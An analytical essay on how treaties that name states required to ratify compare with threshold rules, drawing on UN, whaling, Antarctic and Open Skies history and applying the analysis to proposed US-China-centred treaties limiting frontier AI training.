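A treaty is much more likely to take effect if one state can stay out. If each of five states is 90 per cent likely to ratify, a treaty that needs any four of them has a 92 per cent chance of taking effect, against 59 per cent if it needs all five. A treaty that needs all five would match that 92 per cent chance only if each state were about 98 per cent likely to ratify.

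The table gives every state the same chance of ratifying, so it doesn't show the effect of a single reluctant one. If four states are each 99 per cent likely to ratify and a fifth is 10 per cent likely, a treaty that requires all five has about a 10 per cent chance of taking effect, which is no better than if it required 44 states that were each 95 per cent likely to ratify.

A longer list also takes longer to complete, even when no state refuses. Suppose every listed state is certain to ratify, each takes two years on average, and a state that has already waited a year is no closer to ratifying than it was at the start. With five states outstanding, the first ratification takes 2/5 of a year on average, the next 2/4, and so on until the last state, which takes another two years. The whole list takes about 4.6 years. A list of two takes 3 years and a list of 44 takes 8.7, so under these assumptions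 a very long list is slow but still feasible. If the treaty required any four of the five states instead of all five, it would take only 2.6 years.

### Why states do not decide independently

States wait for rivals, copy allies and react to the same events, which changes the odds a great deal, sometimes for the better. If five states are each 90 per cent likely to ratify and decide independently, all five ratify 59 per cent of the time. If they always act together, that rises to 90 per cent, but a more lenient rule requiring any four of the five would then be met no more often. If no two of them ever refuse at once, all five ratify only half the time, while at least four always do.

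Some evidence suggests that ratifications cluster. *State commitments and inhumane conventional weapons* argues that a country is more likely to join treaties against such weapons if it is a democracy or if many of its neighbours have joined, and that an insecure environment prevents or delays ratification. If the listed states are neighbours, they could therefore all ratify quickly in calm times, but one security crisis could stall ratification completely.

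A state that waits for a rival to ratify does more damage than one that copies an ally. Even a list of two states can stall if each will ratify only after the other. States can avoid this by depositing their ratifications together, but they have to trust each other enough to arrange it.

### Lists that worked

The Charter of the United Nations is the best example in favour of a short list. Article 110, in the United Nations' *Chapter XIX*, required ratification by China, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States, and by a majority of the other signatories. The Charter entered into force on 24 October 1945, less than four months after governments signed it on 26 June.

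Only the five powers could each, on its own, keep the Charter from taking effect by not ratifying it. According to the United Nations register, Canada and Australia did not ratify until November, and Belgium did not ratify until 27 December. If every signatory had been required to ratify, the Charter would have taken effect at least two months later.

The whaling convention of December 1946 needed six ratifications and named five of the states that had to ratify: the Netherlands, Norway, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States. The US Government's *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946) lists the date each state deposited its ratification. The Soviet Union supplied the sixth on 11 September 1948, and the last named state, the Netherlands, ratified on 10 November, when the convention took effect. Naming the five therefore delayed the convention by two months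 compared with requiring any six. Britain and the United States had ratified by July 1947, but neither had to accept the convention's limits until the Soviet Union and the Netherlands did too.

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which reserves the continent for peaceful purposes and opens it to scientists, had a longer list, since all twelve signatories had to ratify. The United Nations' *The Antarctic Treaty* (1961) shows that nine had ratified by 2 November 1960. Argentina, Australia and Chile, all of which claimed territory there, deposited their ratifications together on 23 June 1961, and the treaty took effect that day, almost 19 months after signature. If each state had decided independently with a 90 per cent chance of ratifying, the chance of all twelve ratifying would have been only 28 per cent.

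### Short lists that stalled

Whaling governments had also tried shorter lists, with worse results. The convention of 1931 needed eight members to take effect, and these had to include Norway and Britain. In December 1932 Anthony Eden, then a junior minister at the Foreign Office, told Parliament that Britain meant to ratify "as soon as possible" but had to pass a law first (Hansard, 1932). *Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (Marinkovitch, 1936) shows that eight states had joined by 25 January 1933, among them Monaco, Nicaragua and Sudan, but that Britain did not ratify until 18 October 1934. Naming just two states, both willing, thus delayed the convention by almost 21 months. Without Britain, though, the early members would have had little whaling to regulate apart from Norway's.

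In the 1940s the whaling states twice had to bypass their own lists of required parties. A 1944 protocol could not take effect until every listed government had joined, and by October 1945 only Ireland had not. Ireland was hardly a whaling power, so six of the others signed the *Supplementary Protocol Regarding The Entry Into Force Of The 1944 Protocol* (1945) to bring the earlier protocol into force without it.

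A month later they wrote another full list, of eleven governments, into the *Protocol To The International Agreement For The Regulation Of Whaling*, but this time they split the treaty. The limit on the catch would bind the governments that had ratified once there were three of them. Only a few provisions, including a longer whaling season for 1946–47, would take effect only when all eleven had ratified. When Mexico and the Netherlands still had not ratified in March 1947, ten governments agreed to the *Supplementary Protocol Regarding The Entry Into Force Of The 1945 Protocol* (1947), with five weeks of the extended season left.

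These repairs were quick because the groups were small and the missing states did not matter much. They also show that a short list can be drawn up carelessly. By the end of 1946 the drafters had stopped listing every state and named only five, including the Netherlands, which was again the last to ratify.

The Open Skies Treaty had a much longer wait. Governments signed it on 24 March 1992 to let each member fly unarmed observation aircraft over the others' territory. Each member had to accept a set number of flights a year. According to NTI's *Treaty on Open Skies*, the treaty needed 20 ratifications, including those of its two depositaries, Canada and Hungary, and of every state that had to accept eight or more flights. Together, these required states numbered eleven. The clause identified states by flight quota instead of by name, but the treaty set the quotas, so everybody knew which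 states they were.

Canada ratified in July 1992, France a year later and Germany in January 1994, according to the Government of Canada's *Treaty on Open Skies, Helsinki, 24 March 1992*. Russia and Belarus, which counted as one group with a shared quota of 42 flights, took until 2 November 2001. Belarus's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that Belarus ratified in May 2001 but deposited its instrument six months later, at the same time as Russia. The treaty entered into force on 1 January 2002, almost ten years after signature.

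A looser clause would have brought little of the Open Skies Treaty into force sooner. The most important flights were those over the United States and those over Russia and Belarus. Each side had a quota of 42, and no other required state had more than 12. Starting without Russia and Belarus would have meant losing half of those flights. Although their delay is good evidence that a short list can be slow, it gives little reason to think that naming them was a mistake.

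### The same continent, three lists

The Antarctic states have used full lists three times. Their 1991 environmental protocol, which bans mining, could not take effect until all 26 states that then had a vote in Antarctic decisions had ratified it. Japan was the last to ratify, in December 1997, according to Down To Earth's *A historic agreement to conserve Antarctica becomes a legally-binding treaty*. The protocol took effect the following month.

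In 2005 the voting states adopted an annex on liability, which would make the operator of an expedition or station pay if it fails to deal with an environmental emergency it caused. The UK Government's *Liability Annex* explains that all 28 states that adopted the annex must approve it before it takes effect. Daily Maverick (2025) reported that nine had still not done so twenty years later: Argentina, Belgium, Brazil, Bulgaria, China, India, Japan, South Korea and the United States.

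| Treaty | States that had to ratify | From adoption or signature to entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| UN Charter | 5, plus a majority of the rest | 4 months |
| Antarctic Treaty | 12 | 19 months |
| Whaling convention, 1946 | 5, plus any other signatory | 23 months |
| Whaling convention, 1931 | 2, plus any six others | 3 years 4 months |
| Antarctic environmental protocol | 26 | 6 years 3 months |
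| Open Skies Treaty | 11 | 9 years 9 months |
| Antarctic liability annex | 28 | Not in force after 20 years |

The contents of the three Antarctic agreements explain the delays better than the length of their lists. The 1959 treaty benefited its signatories considerably, whereas the liability annex mainly exposes their own expeditions to bills. The wait did grow with the list, but the annex needed only two more states than the environmental protocol and has already taken more than three times as long. Cutting the list to the twelve states that brought the original treaty into force would not have brought the annex into force, because four of them (Argentina, Belgium, Japan and the United States) are among the nine that have yet to ratify it.

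Outside Antarctica, the length of the list predicts even less about how long a treaty takes to enter into force. The treaty that named two states took longer than the one that named twelve, and the treaty that named eleven took longer than the one that named 26. START I, which required five states to ratify, took more than three years.

### What the listed states got

Treaties took effect fastest when the listed states had helped write the text, their governments wanted it, and they gained something from it that they would not have had otherwise. Helping write the text seems to matter least. Russia helped write the Open Skies Treaty, and the United States and China helped write the test ban, but none of them ratified quickly. A legislature may have different priorities from the diplomats who wrote the text, or its majority may have changed by the time it votes. Britain's government of 1932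 was willing to ratify, but still needed almost two years to get from a draft bill to ratification.

The gains for the named states are easier to see. The five powers named in the United Nations Charter became permanent members of the Security Council, with a veto over its main decisions. Under Article 109, changes proposed by a conference to revise the Charter also take effect only if all five ratify them.

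The twelve Antarctic signatories gave up little. Seven of them claimed territory on the continent, sometimes the same territory, and other countries recognised no claims. Article IV protected all these positions, as the Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty (2020) notes, and ruled out new claims. The twelve also got permanent places at the meetings that govern the continent, where decisions must be unanimous. A state that joined later would have a place only while it did substantial research in Antarctica.

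Joining the whaling convention placed little burden on a government. Its limit for Antarctic waters was 16,000 "blue-whale units" a season, the same as in the 1945 protocol. One unit was one blue whale, two fin whales or six sei whales. A government could exempt itself from a later rule change by objecting within 90 days, and any member could leave in June of any year with about six months' notice.

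The key states on the successful lists had done much of their bargaining before signature, and the treaty text already contained the concessions they had won. These lists therefore do not show that key states stopped bargaining once a clause named them. Other states may prefer early bargaining to a holdout after signature, because they can see all the concessions before they commit. But the concessions can be large. The Charter's privileges have lasted eighty years, and the whaling states secured quick agreement by adopting rules that any of them could refuse.

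### Lists that states choose for themselves

The record of successful lists has a further weakness as evidence. Governments tend to accept a place on a list when they already expect to ratify, and negotiators tend to name states they expect to join. All the listed states can therefore ratify without the list having caused any of them to do so. India was an unusual case because negotiators put it on the test ban's list against its will.

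The past success of lists can be misleading if negotiators used them only on easy subjects. Suppose that each of five states is independently 99 per cent likely to ratify a treaty on an easy subject and 80 per cent likely to ratify one on a hard subject. A treaty that names all five then has a 95 per cent chance of taking effect if its subject is easy and a 33 per cent chance if it is hard. If negotiators name all five only on easy subjects, their lists will nearly always succeed. Someone who relies on that record when writing a treaty on a hard subject will expect a 95 per cent chance of success, when the actual chance is 33 per cent.

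The bias can also run the other way. Negotiators have most reason to demand a rival's ratification when they distrust that rival, and distrust slows ratification under any clause. This would make lists look worse than they are. *Explaining Variations in Treaty Entry into Force Thresholds* (Diallo, 2014), a paper written for an undergraduate course, reports a pattern that fits this. Of the 74 multilateral treaties it covered, 21 concerned human rights, and only one of those 21 required ratification by particular states or by an economic, geographic or other group. Diallo argues that states use such conditions where they fear free riders, and a promise to treat one's own citizens decently loses little value if a neighbour refuses to make it.

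The terms of a treaty add to the difficulty, because negotiators choose them along with the clause. In *Contesting an International Environmental Agreement*, Cole, Lake and Zissimos model negotiators who decide together how many ratifications a treaty requires and how much it demands of its members, knowing that lobbies at home will fight over ratification. If drafters soften the terms to win over the states they have named, the treaty may take effect on time but achieve less, and it would look like a success to anyone who compared only waiting times.

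### What the statistics cover

Very little statistical work bears on the question. The obvious source is the random sample of agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security that Koremenos used in *The Continent of International Law* to study how states design agreements. Because the agreements were drawn at random, they are not just famous successes and failures. The book has chapters on duration, withdrawal, disputes, monitoring and punishment, but none on entry into force, though an appendix covers selection problems in data on international cooperation. Diallo took some treaties from the same sample to study which subjects attract demanding conditions for entry into force, but did not measure how long the treaties then took to enter into force. The study also put named states and weighted thresholds in the same category, so it cannot distinguish a list from a rule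 like Kyoto's.

Other researchers have studied ratification without isolating the effect of a list. Spilker and Koubi, in *The effects of treaty legality and domestic institutional hurdles*, examined about 220 environmental treaties and found that states were less likely to ratify when a treaty imposed hard legal obligations or when their constitutions required a supermajority for ratification. Any fair test of lists would have to account for both. *Reaching for the Threshold* argues that minimum participation rules generally make ratification easier. Ten years earlier, *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015) observed that almost all environmental treaties set a minimum number of ratifications, yet "little is known about its effectiveness".

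No published study seems to have compared treaties that name required states with treaties that require only a certain number of ratifications, either on how long they take to enter into force or on how often they never do. A researcher could start by coding the entry-into-force clause and ratification dates of every multilateral agreement in Koremenos's sample. Full lists are uncommon outside small groups of states, though, so a random sample may contain too few of them to give a clear answer. It would also leave out treaties that governments never finished because they could not agree on which states to name.

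## Agreements among a few leading AI states

An AI treaty seems well suited to a short list of states that must ratify. Companies in the United States and China build most of the strongest models, and a limit that bound only one of the two countries would leave the other free to overtake it. But ratification can take years and AI changes within months, so the states that matter may change between the end of negotiations and the date the treaty takes effect.

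### What the agreements and drafts require

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty commits governments to keeping AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It takes effect about three months after its fifth ratification, provided at least three of the five come from the organisation's members. As of March 2026 it had not yet taken effect, according to the page *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* on Kris Yotam's wiki. None of the five has to be a leading AI state. That suits the subject, because a government can protect its citizens from unfair decisions by AI whatever the United States or China does.

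On 16 July 2026, China and 28 other countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Iran, Vietnam and others signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) calls the first 29 countries founding members but doesn't mention how many must ratify. The organisation's aims include wider cooperation and better access to AI, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). It can pursue those aims with almost any membership, so there is little need for the agreement to name states that must ratify.

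The proposals for strict limits are all drafts by researchers and campaigners. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) would ban AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP). These are the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs, and their total is a rough measure of how capable a model will be. The treaty would take effect 60 days after any two states ratified it, so two countries with no AI companies could start it. The draft bans using such systems as well as building them, so the first two countries to ratify would have to stop using existing models above the limit while all other countries carried on. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that there were already 50 to 100 such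 models by mid-2025.

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, until somebody knows how to make it safe. Their draft treaty would ban new training above 10²⁴ FLOP but let people keep using existing models. States would put all but the smallest groups of AI chips into monitored facilities. A council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its only members at first. Each could veto the council's decisions, and together they could amend the treaty. Even a training run a hundred times smaller than the limit would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors.

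None of the draft's 15 articles sets a condition for the treaty to take effect, although two contain deadlines that run from the date it does. If governments adopted the text unchanged, the default in the Vienna Convention would apply, and every negotiating state would have to ratify. If only the United States and China negotiated the treaty, this would have the same effect as naming them both in the text, but if twenty governments did, any one of them could block it. The omission is probably an oversight, since Scher and colleagues offer the text as an illustration and leave many details to later annexes. In any case, the treaty could hardly work without both the United States and China, because the approvals it requires would be impossible to get.

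*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, shares much of this text but has a council of 15. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats, all the treaty's members would elect ten more states, and a majority of the council would make most decisions. This draft also has no entry-into-force clause. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) recommend a treaty under which governments would pause work on a model if their AI safety institutes judged the risk unacceptable. Their treaty has no entry-into-force clause either, but they write that the parties "would need to include the US and China" for it to be effective.

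| Draft | When it would take effect | Place of the United States and China | How a state leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 60 days after any two ratifications | None | 6 months' notice |
| Scher and colleagues | Not stated | The only initial council members, each with a veto | 12 months' notice, and it gives up its large groups of AI chips |
| *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty* | Not stated | Two of the five reserved council seats | 12 months' notice, and it gives up its large groups of AI chips |
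| Scholefield and colleagues | Not stated | Both needed for the treaty to be effective | Not stated |

### Two rivals

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts American AI models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Suppose a treaty stops all work on stronger models in each state as soon as that state ratifies. The United States would lose its whole lead if it ratified seven months before China, and the gap would double to 14 months if China ratified seven months before the United States. A real limit would slow progress without stopping it, so the losses would be smaller, but neither government would have much reason to go first. If the treaty names both states, it binds neither until both have ratified, so the order doesn't matter.

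Naming both states also has little downside for them. Neither is likely to restrain itself alone for long, so each already has a veto in practice and can credibly threaten to drop the deal, as states in a two-party deal usually can. Either could hold out for concessions, but it could do that under any entry-into-force clause.

If a worldwide treaty names the United States and China as states that must ratify, other countries, such as Japan and Canada, cannot begin their part of it until both have ratified. Some of what they would do under the treaty might be useful by itself. Scholefield and colleagues list several measures that governments could adopt fairly soon, such as security audits of AI developers, a duty on cloud companies to check who rents their chips, and procedures for reporting harm. Governments could put these into national law, or into a separate agreement that takes effect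 after a few ratifications.

A government can also protect itself without a list in the treaty by setting its own condition for joining. Russia's parliament did this with START I, and the US Senate could approve an AI treaty on condition that the president deposits the ratification only after China has deposited its own. Such a condition delays only that state's obligations, so the other states can start without it. If the United States and China both set one, each would wait for the other, so they would have to deposit their ratifications together.

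### When a third name is worth adding

Suppose the United States and China have both ratified. The treaty is worth 10 to them if a third state joins and 6 if it doesn't, and that state is 80 per cent likely to ratify. If the treaty doesn't name the third state, its average value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2. If the treaty names it, a refusal stops the treaty from taking effect and leaves the two with nothing, so the average falls to 0.8 × 10 = 8. Naming the third state would be better for them only if it raised that state's chance of ratifying above 92 per cent.

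Naming the third state can become the better choice if that state would catch up while the other two hold back. A treaty without it might then be worth −5, so leaving it unnamed gives an average of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7, while naming it gives 8.

More generally, let *p* be the chance that the state ratifies, *V* the treaty's value with it and *W* the value without it. The treaty's expected value is *pV* if it names the state and *pV* + (1 − *p*)*W* if it doesn't. So if naming the state doesn't affect its chance of ratifying, doing so helps only when *W* is negative, meaning that the treaty without that state would be worse than no treaty.

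Few third states seem to pass this test yet. Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States and China stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up in a couple of years. They think a halt must eventually cover every country. But even a halt by the two powers alone would have some value, and they could use the time to get other countries to join.

Much of the pressure on other states to join would also depend on the treaty being in force. Under the draft, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the equipment to make them, to non-members. Like the trade limits in the Chemical Weapons Convention, these restrictions would start only when the treaty took effect, so a listed state could delay the penalties meant to make it join by not ratifying.

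The draft would also let members sabotage or bomb a country's data centres as a last resort if there were credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence, even if it had never joined. Scher and colleagues base this on the right of self-defence. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty does not bind states without their consent, but a state facing this threat would not be very free to refuse. Some governments might therefore demand a place on the list of required ratifiers so that they could veto rules that others could enforce on them. This seems a stronger argument for a longer list than the usual one about free riders, although it protects those governments without making the treaty more likely to take effect.

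### Who would be on a longer list

The plan depends on tracking every new AI chip, which is feasible because so few companies can make one. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. ASML in the Netherlands is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest circuits, and two or three companies, mainly South Korean, make most of the fast memory these processors need.

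Dutch cooperation is close to indispensable, even though the Netherlands is not about to overtake the United States in AI. If the Netherlands stayed outside the treaty, inspectors could not track ASML's chipmaking machines, and another state outside the treaty could buy them. But requiring Dutch ratification before the treaty takes effect would let a coalition crisis in the Netherlands delay a pact between the United States and China. The treaty mostly needs Dutch export controls and access for inspectors, and the Netherlands could agree to both in a separate arrangement before it ratified.

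Taiwan could not be on a list of states, because China regards it as part of its own territory and would not sign a treaty that treated it as a state. Scher and colleagues draw on the Non-Proliferation Treaty for a solution. Taiwan is not a party to that treaty, but it has declared that it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it accepts inspections under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. A similar agreement could cover TSMC's factories.

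An ordinary condition naming certain states requires only that they ratify, so it would not guarantee such an agreement. Negotiators could add a condition that inspectors must have access to the factories before the treaty takes effect. That would in practice give Taiwan's government a veto, which China might dislike as much as Taiwan signing the treaty.

A treaty might require ratification by eight named states, such as the Security Council's five permanent members, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. If each were independently 90 per cent likely to ratify, the chance of all eight doing so would be 43 per cent. Requiring only the United States, China and any four of the other six would raise the chance to 80 per cent, close to the 81 per cent for the United States and China alone. This looser rule would matter most for a country like Russia, which has far less AI computing power than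 the United States or China but would have the same veto as they do if all eight had to ratify.

Any such list would soon be out of date. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 11,000 in two years and 1,200 in four, so many more countries could afford to build it. They could also build the data centres quickly. Finke notes that the fastest expansion of a leading AI facility so far took around four months. A state left off the list could become a serious developer while other states were still ratifying the treaty.

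Naming the states prevents others from gaining a veto before the treaty takes effect. If the treaty instead described the states that must ratify, for example as every state in which somebody has trained a model above a certain size, each state that newly met the description would gain a veto. A government that disliked the treaty could get one by paying for a single large training run. A list of names can go out of date, but it only has to stay accurate until the treaty takes effect, after which the treaty's council can deal with newcomers. That is much less of a worry when the listed states can all ratify within a few months.

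### Counting computing power

A weighted threshold could require the main AI states to ratify without naming them. For example, State A might have 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power, State B 15 per cent, and all other states together 10 per cent.

| Share that ratifiers must hold | Who has to ratify |
|---|---|
| Up to 25% | Nobody in particular |
| Above 25%, up to 75% | A, which is enough alone |
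| Above 75%, up to 85% | A, with either B or enough of the others |
| Above 85%, up to 90% | A and B, which are enough together |
| Above 90% | A, B and at least some of the others |

Under a 55 per cent rule like Kyoto's, A could bring the treaty into force alone. Requiring a second ratification would not help much, because any small country could supply it. B's ratification becomes necessary only if the threshold is above 85 per cent, and above 90 per cent the other countries could block the treaty by refusing together. A threshold that requires both rivals and nobody else must therefore lie between 85 and 90 per cent.

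B is indispensable if the threshold is higher than the combined computing power of A and the remaining states. A and B are enough on their own if the threshold is no higher than their combined computing power. Both can be true only if B has more computing power than the remaining states combined, and the window of thresholds that meet both conditions is as wide as that difference, here 15 − 10 = 5.

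The example is close to a published estimate. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025) found about 75 per cent of the computing power in its data in the United States and 15 per cent in China. But those figures date from March 2025, and the data covered perhaps 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total. An error of a few points would matter, because if China had 12 per cent and all other states 13, any threshold high enough to require both the United States and China would also require another state.

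Shares of computing power can also shift before a treaty takes effect. If the others tripled their computing power every year while A and B only doubled theirs, after two years A would hold roughly 67 per cent, B 13 per cent and the others 20 per cent. A threshold of 87 per cent, which at first required only A and B to ratify, would then also require countries with about a third of the others' computing power. Drafters could fix the shares at a base year. Kyoto's drafters used 1990 emissions, and those shares ended up giving Russia a veto in 2001.

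Applying a threshold based on chips would also require a count before the treaty took effect. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, states declare their large groups of chips within 120 days after entry into force, which is too late to provide agreed figures for the threshold. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to suspect each other of hiding chips, which would make earlier figures hard to agree on. Negotiators would also have to decide whether an American company's data centre in the Gulf counts towards the United States or the host country.

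Naming the two states in the treaty would achieve the same result as a threshold without this trouble. A threshold's main political advantage is that it singles nobody out, but this matters little when everyone knows which two states it is meant to cover.

### What a delay would cost

Research continues before a treaty takes effect, so the longer the delay, the less a cap in FLOP restrains developers. If the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, then after *t* years developers can build, under the same cap, systems that would have needed 3ᵗ times as much computing at signature. That factor is 1.4 for a delay as long as the UN Charter's (four months), almost 6 for the Antarctic Treaty's (19 months), and about 40 for START I's (more than three years).

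These figures are rough, because threefold is an average from past years and progress comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress. Drafters could offset some of the loss by writing a cap that falls automatically from the day of signature. Miotti and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute team provide for lowering the cap, but only once the treaty is in force.

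A long enough delay could defeat the purpose of these caps, which is to stop anyone from training a dangerous model. Once a company has trained one, governments have to control how people run it, which takes much more intrusive monitoring. In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence by themselves, but that is no longer safe to assume.

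A signatory's duty not to defeat a treaty's purpose would bar it from building superintelligence, but probably wouldn't bar it from training models somewhat above the cap.

All this makes a long list of required states much harder to defend for AI than for whaling or Antarctica. It is a weaker argument against naming the United States and China, even though either could take years to ratify. Without one of them, a cap would start on time but would not restrain the country its members worried about most.

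### Thirty-four senators

If a treaty names the United States, it also gives a veto to a minority of the US Senate. Ratification needs two thirds of the senators voting, so when all 100 vote, 34 can defeat it. The Chemical Weapons Convention got 74 votes, but the test ban treaty got only 48. Opponents of an AI treaty could raise many objections. Scher and colleagues concede that their proposed treaty would surrender the American lead, impose costs on industry and risk leaking secrets to inspectors. They also concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

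Naming only the United States and China would at least help a president who wanted to win the Senate vote, because once China had ratified, the Senate's approval would bring the treaty into force. A longer list would weaken that argument, as it did for the test ban.

A president can avoid the Senate vote by making an executive agreement, which binds the United States internationally as a treaty does. An executive agreement is quicker to make, but the next president may find it easier to abandon. Finke recounts how the United States left the Paris climate agreement, rejoined it and then began leaving again. China would have to expect the same of an AI executive agreement. Naming both states in the entry-into-force clause would not prevent this, because the clause has no effect once the agreement is in force.

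### Whether a way out can replace a list

A state could join before its rival and leave if the rival stayed out. Whether this is safe depends on how long leaving takes. Suppose the United States, with its seven-month lead, ratifies and stops work on stronger models while China continues. Even if the United States gives notice on the first day, it stays bound until the notice period ends.

| Proposal | Notice period | American lead when it is free again |
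|---|---|---|
| Finke | 4 months | 3 months |
| Miotti | 6 months | 1 month |
| Scher and colleagues | 12 months | None: 5 months behind |

In practice a government would wait some months before giving up on its rival, and would then need more time to restart. If it waited just three months before giving Finke's four months' notice, it would lose its whole lead. China would be worse off if it joined first, because it has no lead. It would be 11 months behind after Finke's notice period and 19 months behind after the longest one.

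Finke chose a four-month notice period for withdrawal because of a different danger, that a country outside the treaty might suddenly obtain enough chips to compete. Members would need to be free again before that country had built its data centre. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw, partly because states have used it controversially in the past. Four months is already fairly short, as nearly three quarters of the 86 agreements in a survey Finke cites had longer notice periods.

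Scher and colleagues want their draft treaty to be hard to leave, since one country's return to the AI race could prompt all the others to follow. A departing state would have to hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips and its chip-making equipment, and members could still use force against it afterwards. But the harder a treaty is to leave, the more a government needs to know before joining who else will be in it. A treaty with that exit clause therefore needs to name at least two states that must ratify before it takes effect.

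Negotiators could also agree that one state's withdrawal ends the treaty for all. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the warships of five powers, had this rule, and Japan eventually gave notice. A full list of required ratifiers ensures that no state is bound before its rivals join. This rule keeps that protection in place if a rival later leaves, though it also lets any member destroy the treaty.

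Finke's main proposal has a similar effect. The agreement would run for five years while a new organisation worked out when it would be safe to relax the limits. If the members couldn't agree on the organisation's conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. If extension needs everyone's consent, any state that wants the limits gone can end them by refusing. Finke suggests that a designated group of members could decide instead, but states would then have to argue again over which of them to name.

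A compromise would be to start the treaty early but let it lapse unless the United States and China had both ratified by a set date. Countries without leading AI companies could accept that easily, because a few months of restraint would affect them little. For the United States, the deadline would have to be well under seven months, and legislatures seldom ratify anything that fast. Such a clause can therefore replace a list of required ratifiers for most countries, but not for the United States and China, which would have to be on the list.

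### The talks of 2026

American and Chinese officials held talks about AI in September and November 2026. A binding agreement between only these two governments would normally take effect once both had ratified it, so they would have little need to discuss which states must ratify. They would face that question later, when they opened the agreement to other states and had to decide whether it should take effect before those states ratified.

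The two governments could also do a good deal without ratifying anything. In 2024 they reached an understanding on limiting AI's control over nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues sketch a sequence that starts with a joint declaration by the two leaders, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other vital systems. The governments would later exchange confidential reports on their most important AI systems and warn each other of very large training runs. They would negotiate a cap only after that. Steps like these would make a wait for ratification less harmful and let each government see how well the other keeps smaller promises before relying on a big one.

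Britain is seeking an agreement among more countries. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a forum of the largest economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

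If the compact is an ordinary G20 declaration, it can apply as soon as leaders adopt it, without ratification. But the G20 works by consensus, so any member could block the wording, as India blocked the test ban in Geneva. Britain could get round an objection by inviting willing governments to sign a separate text. Some of the compact would still work well without some G20 members. If enough large markets demanded disclosure and independent checks from every company that sold AI there, American and Chinese developers would have to comply in those markets even if their own governments had not signed. But a promise to keep the most powerful systems under human control would be worth much less without the two countries that build most of them.
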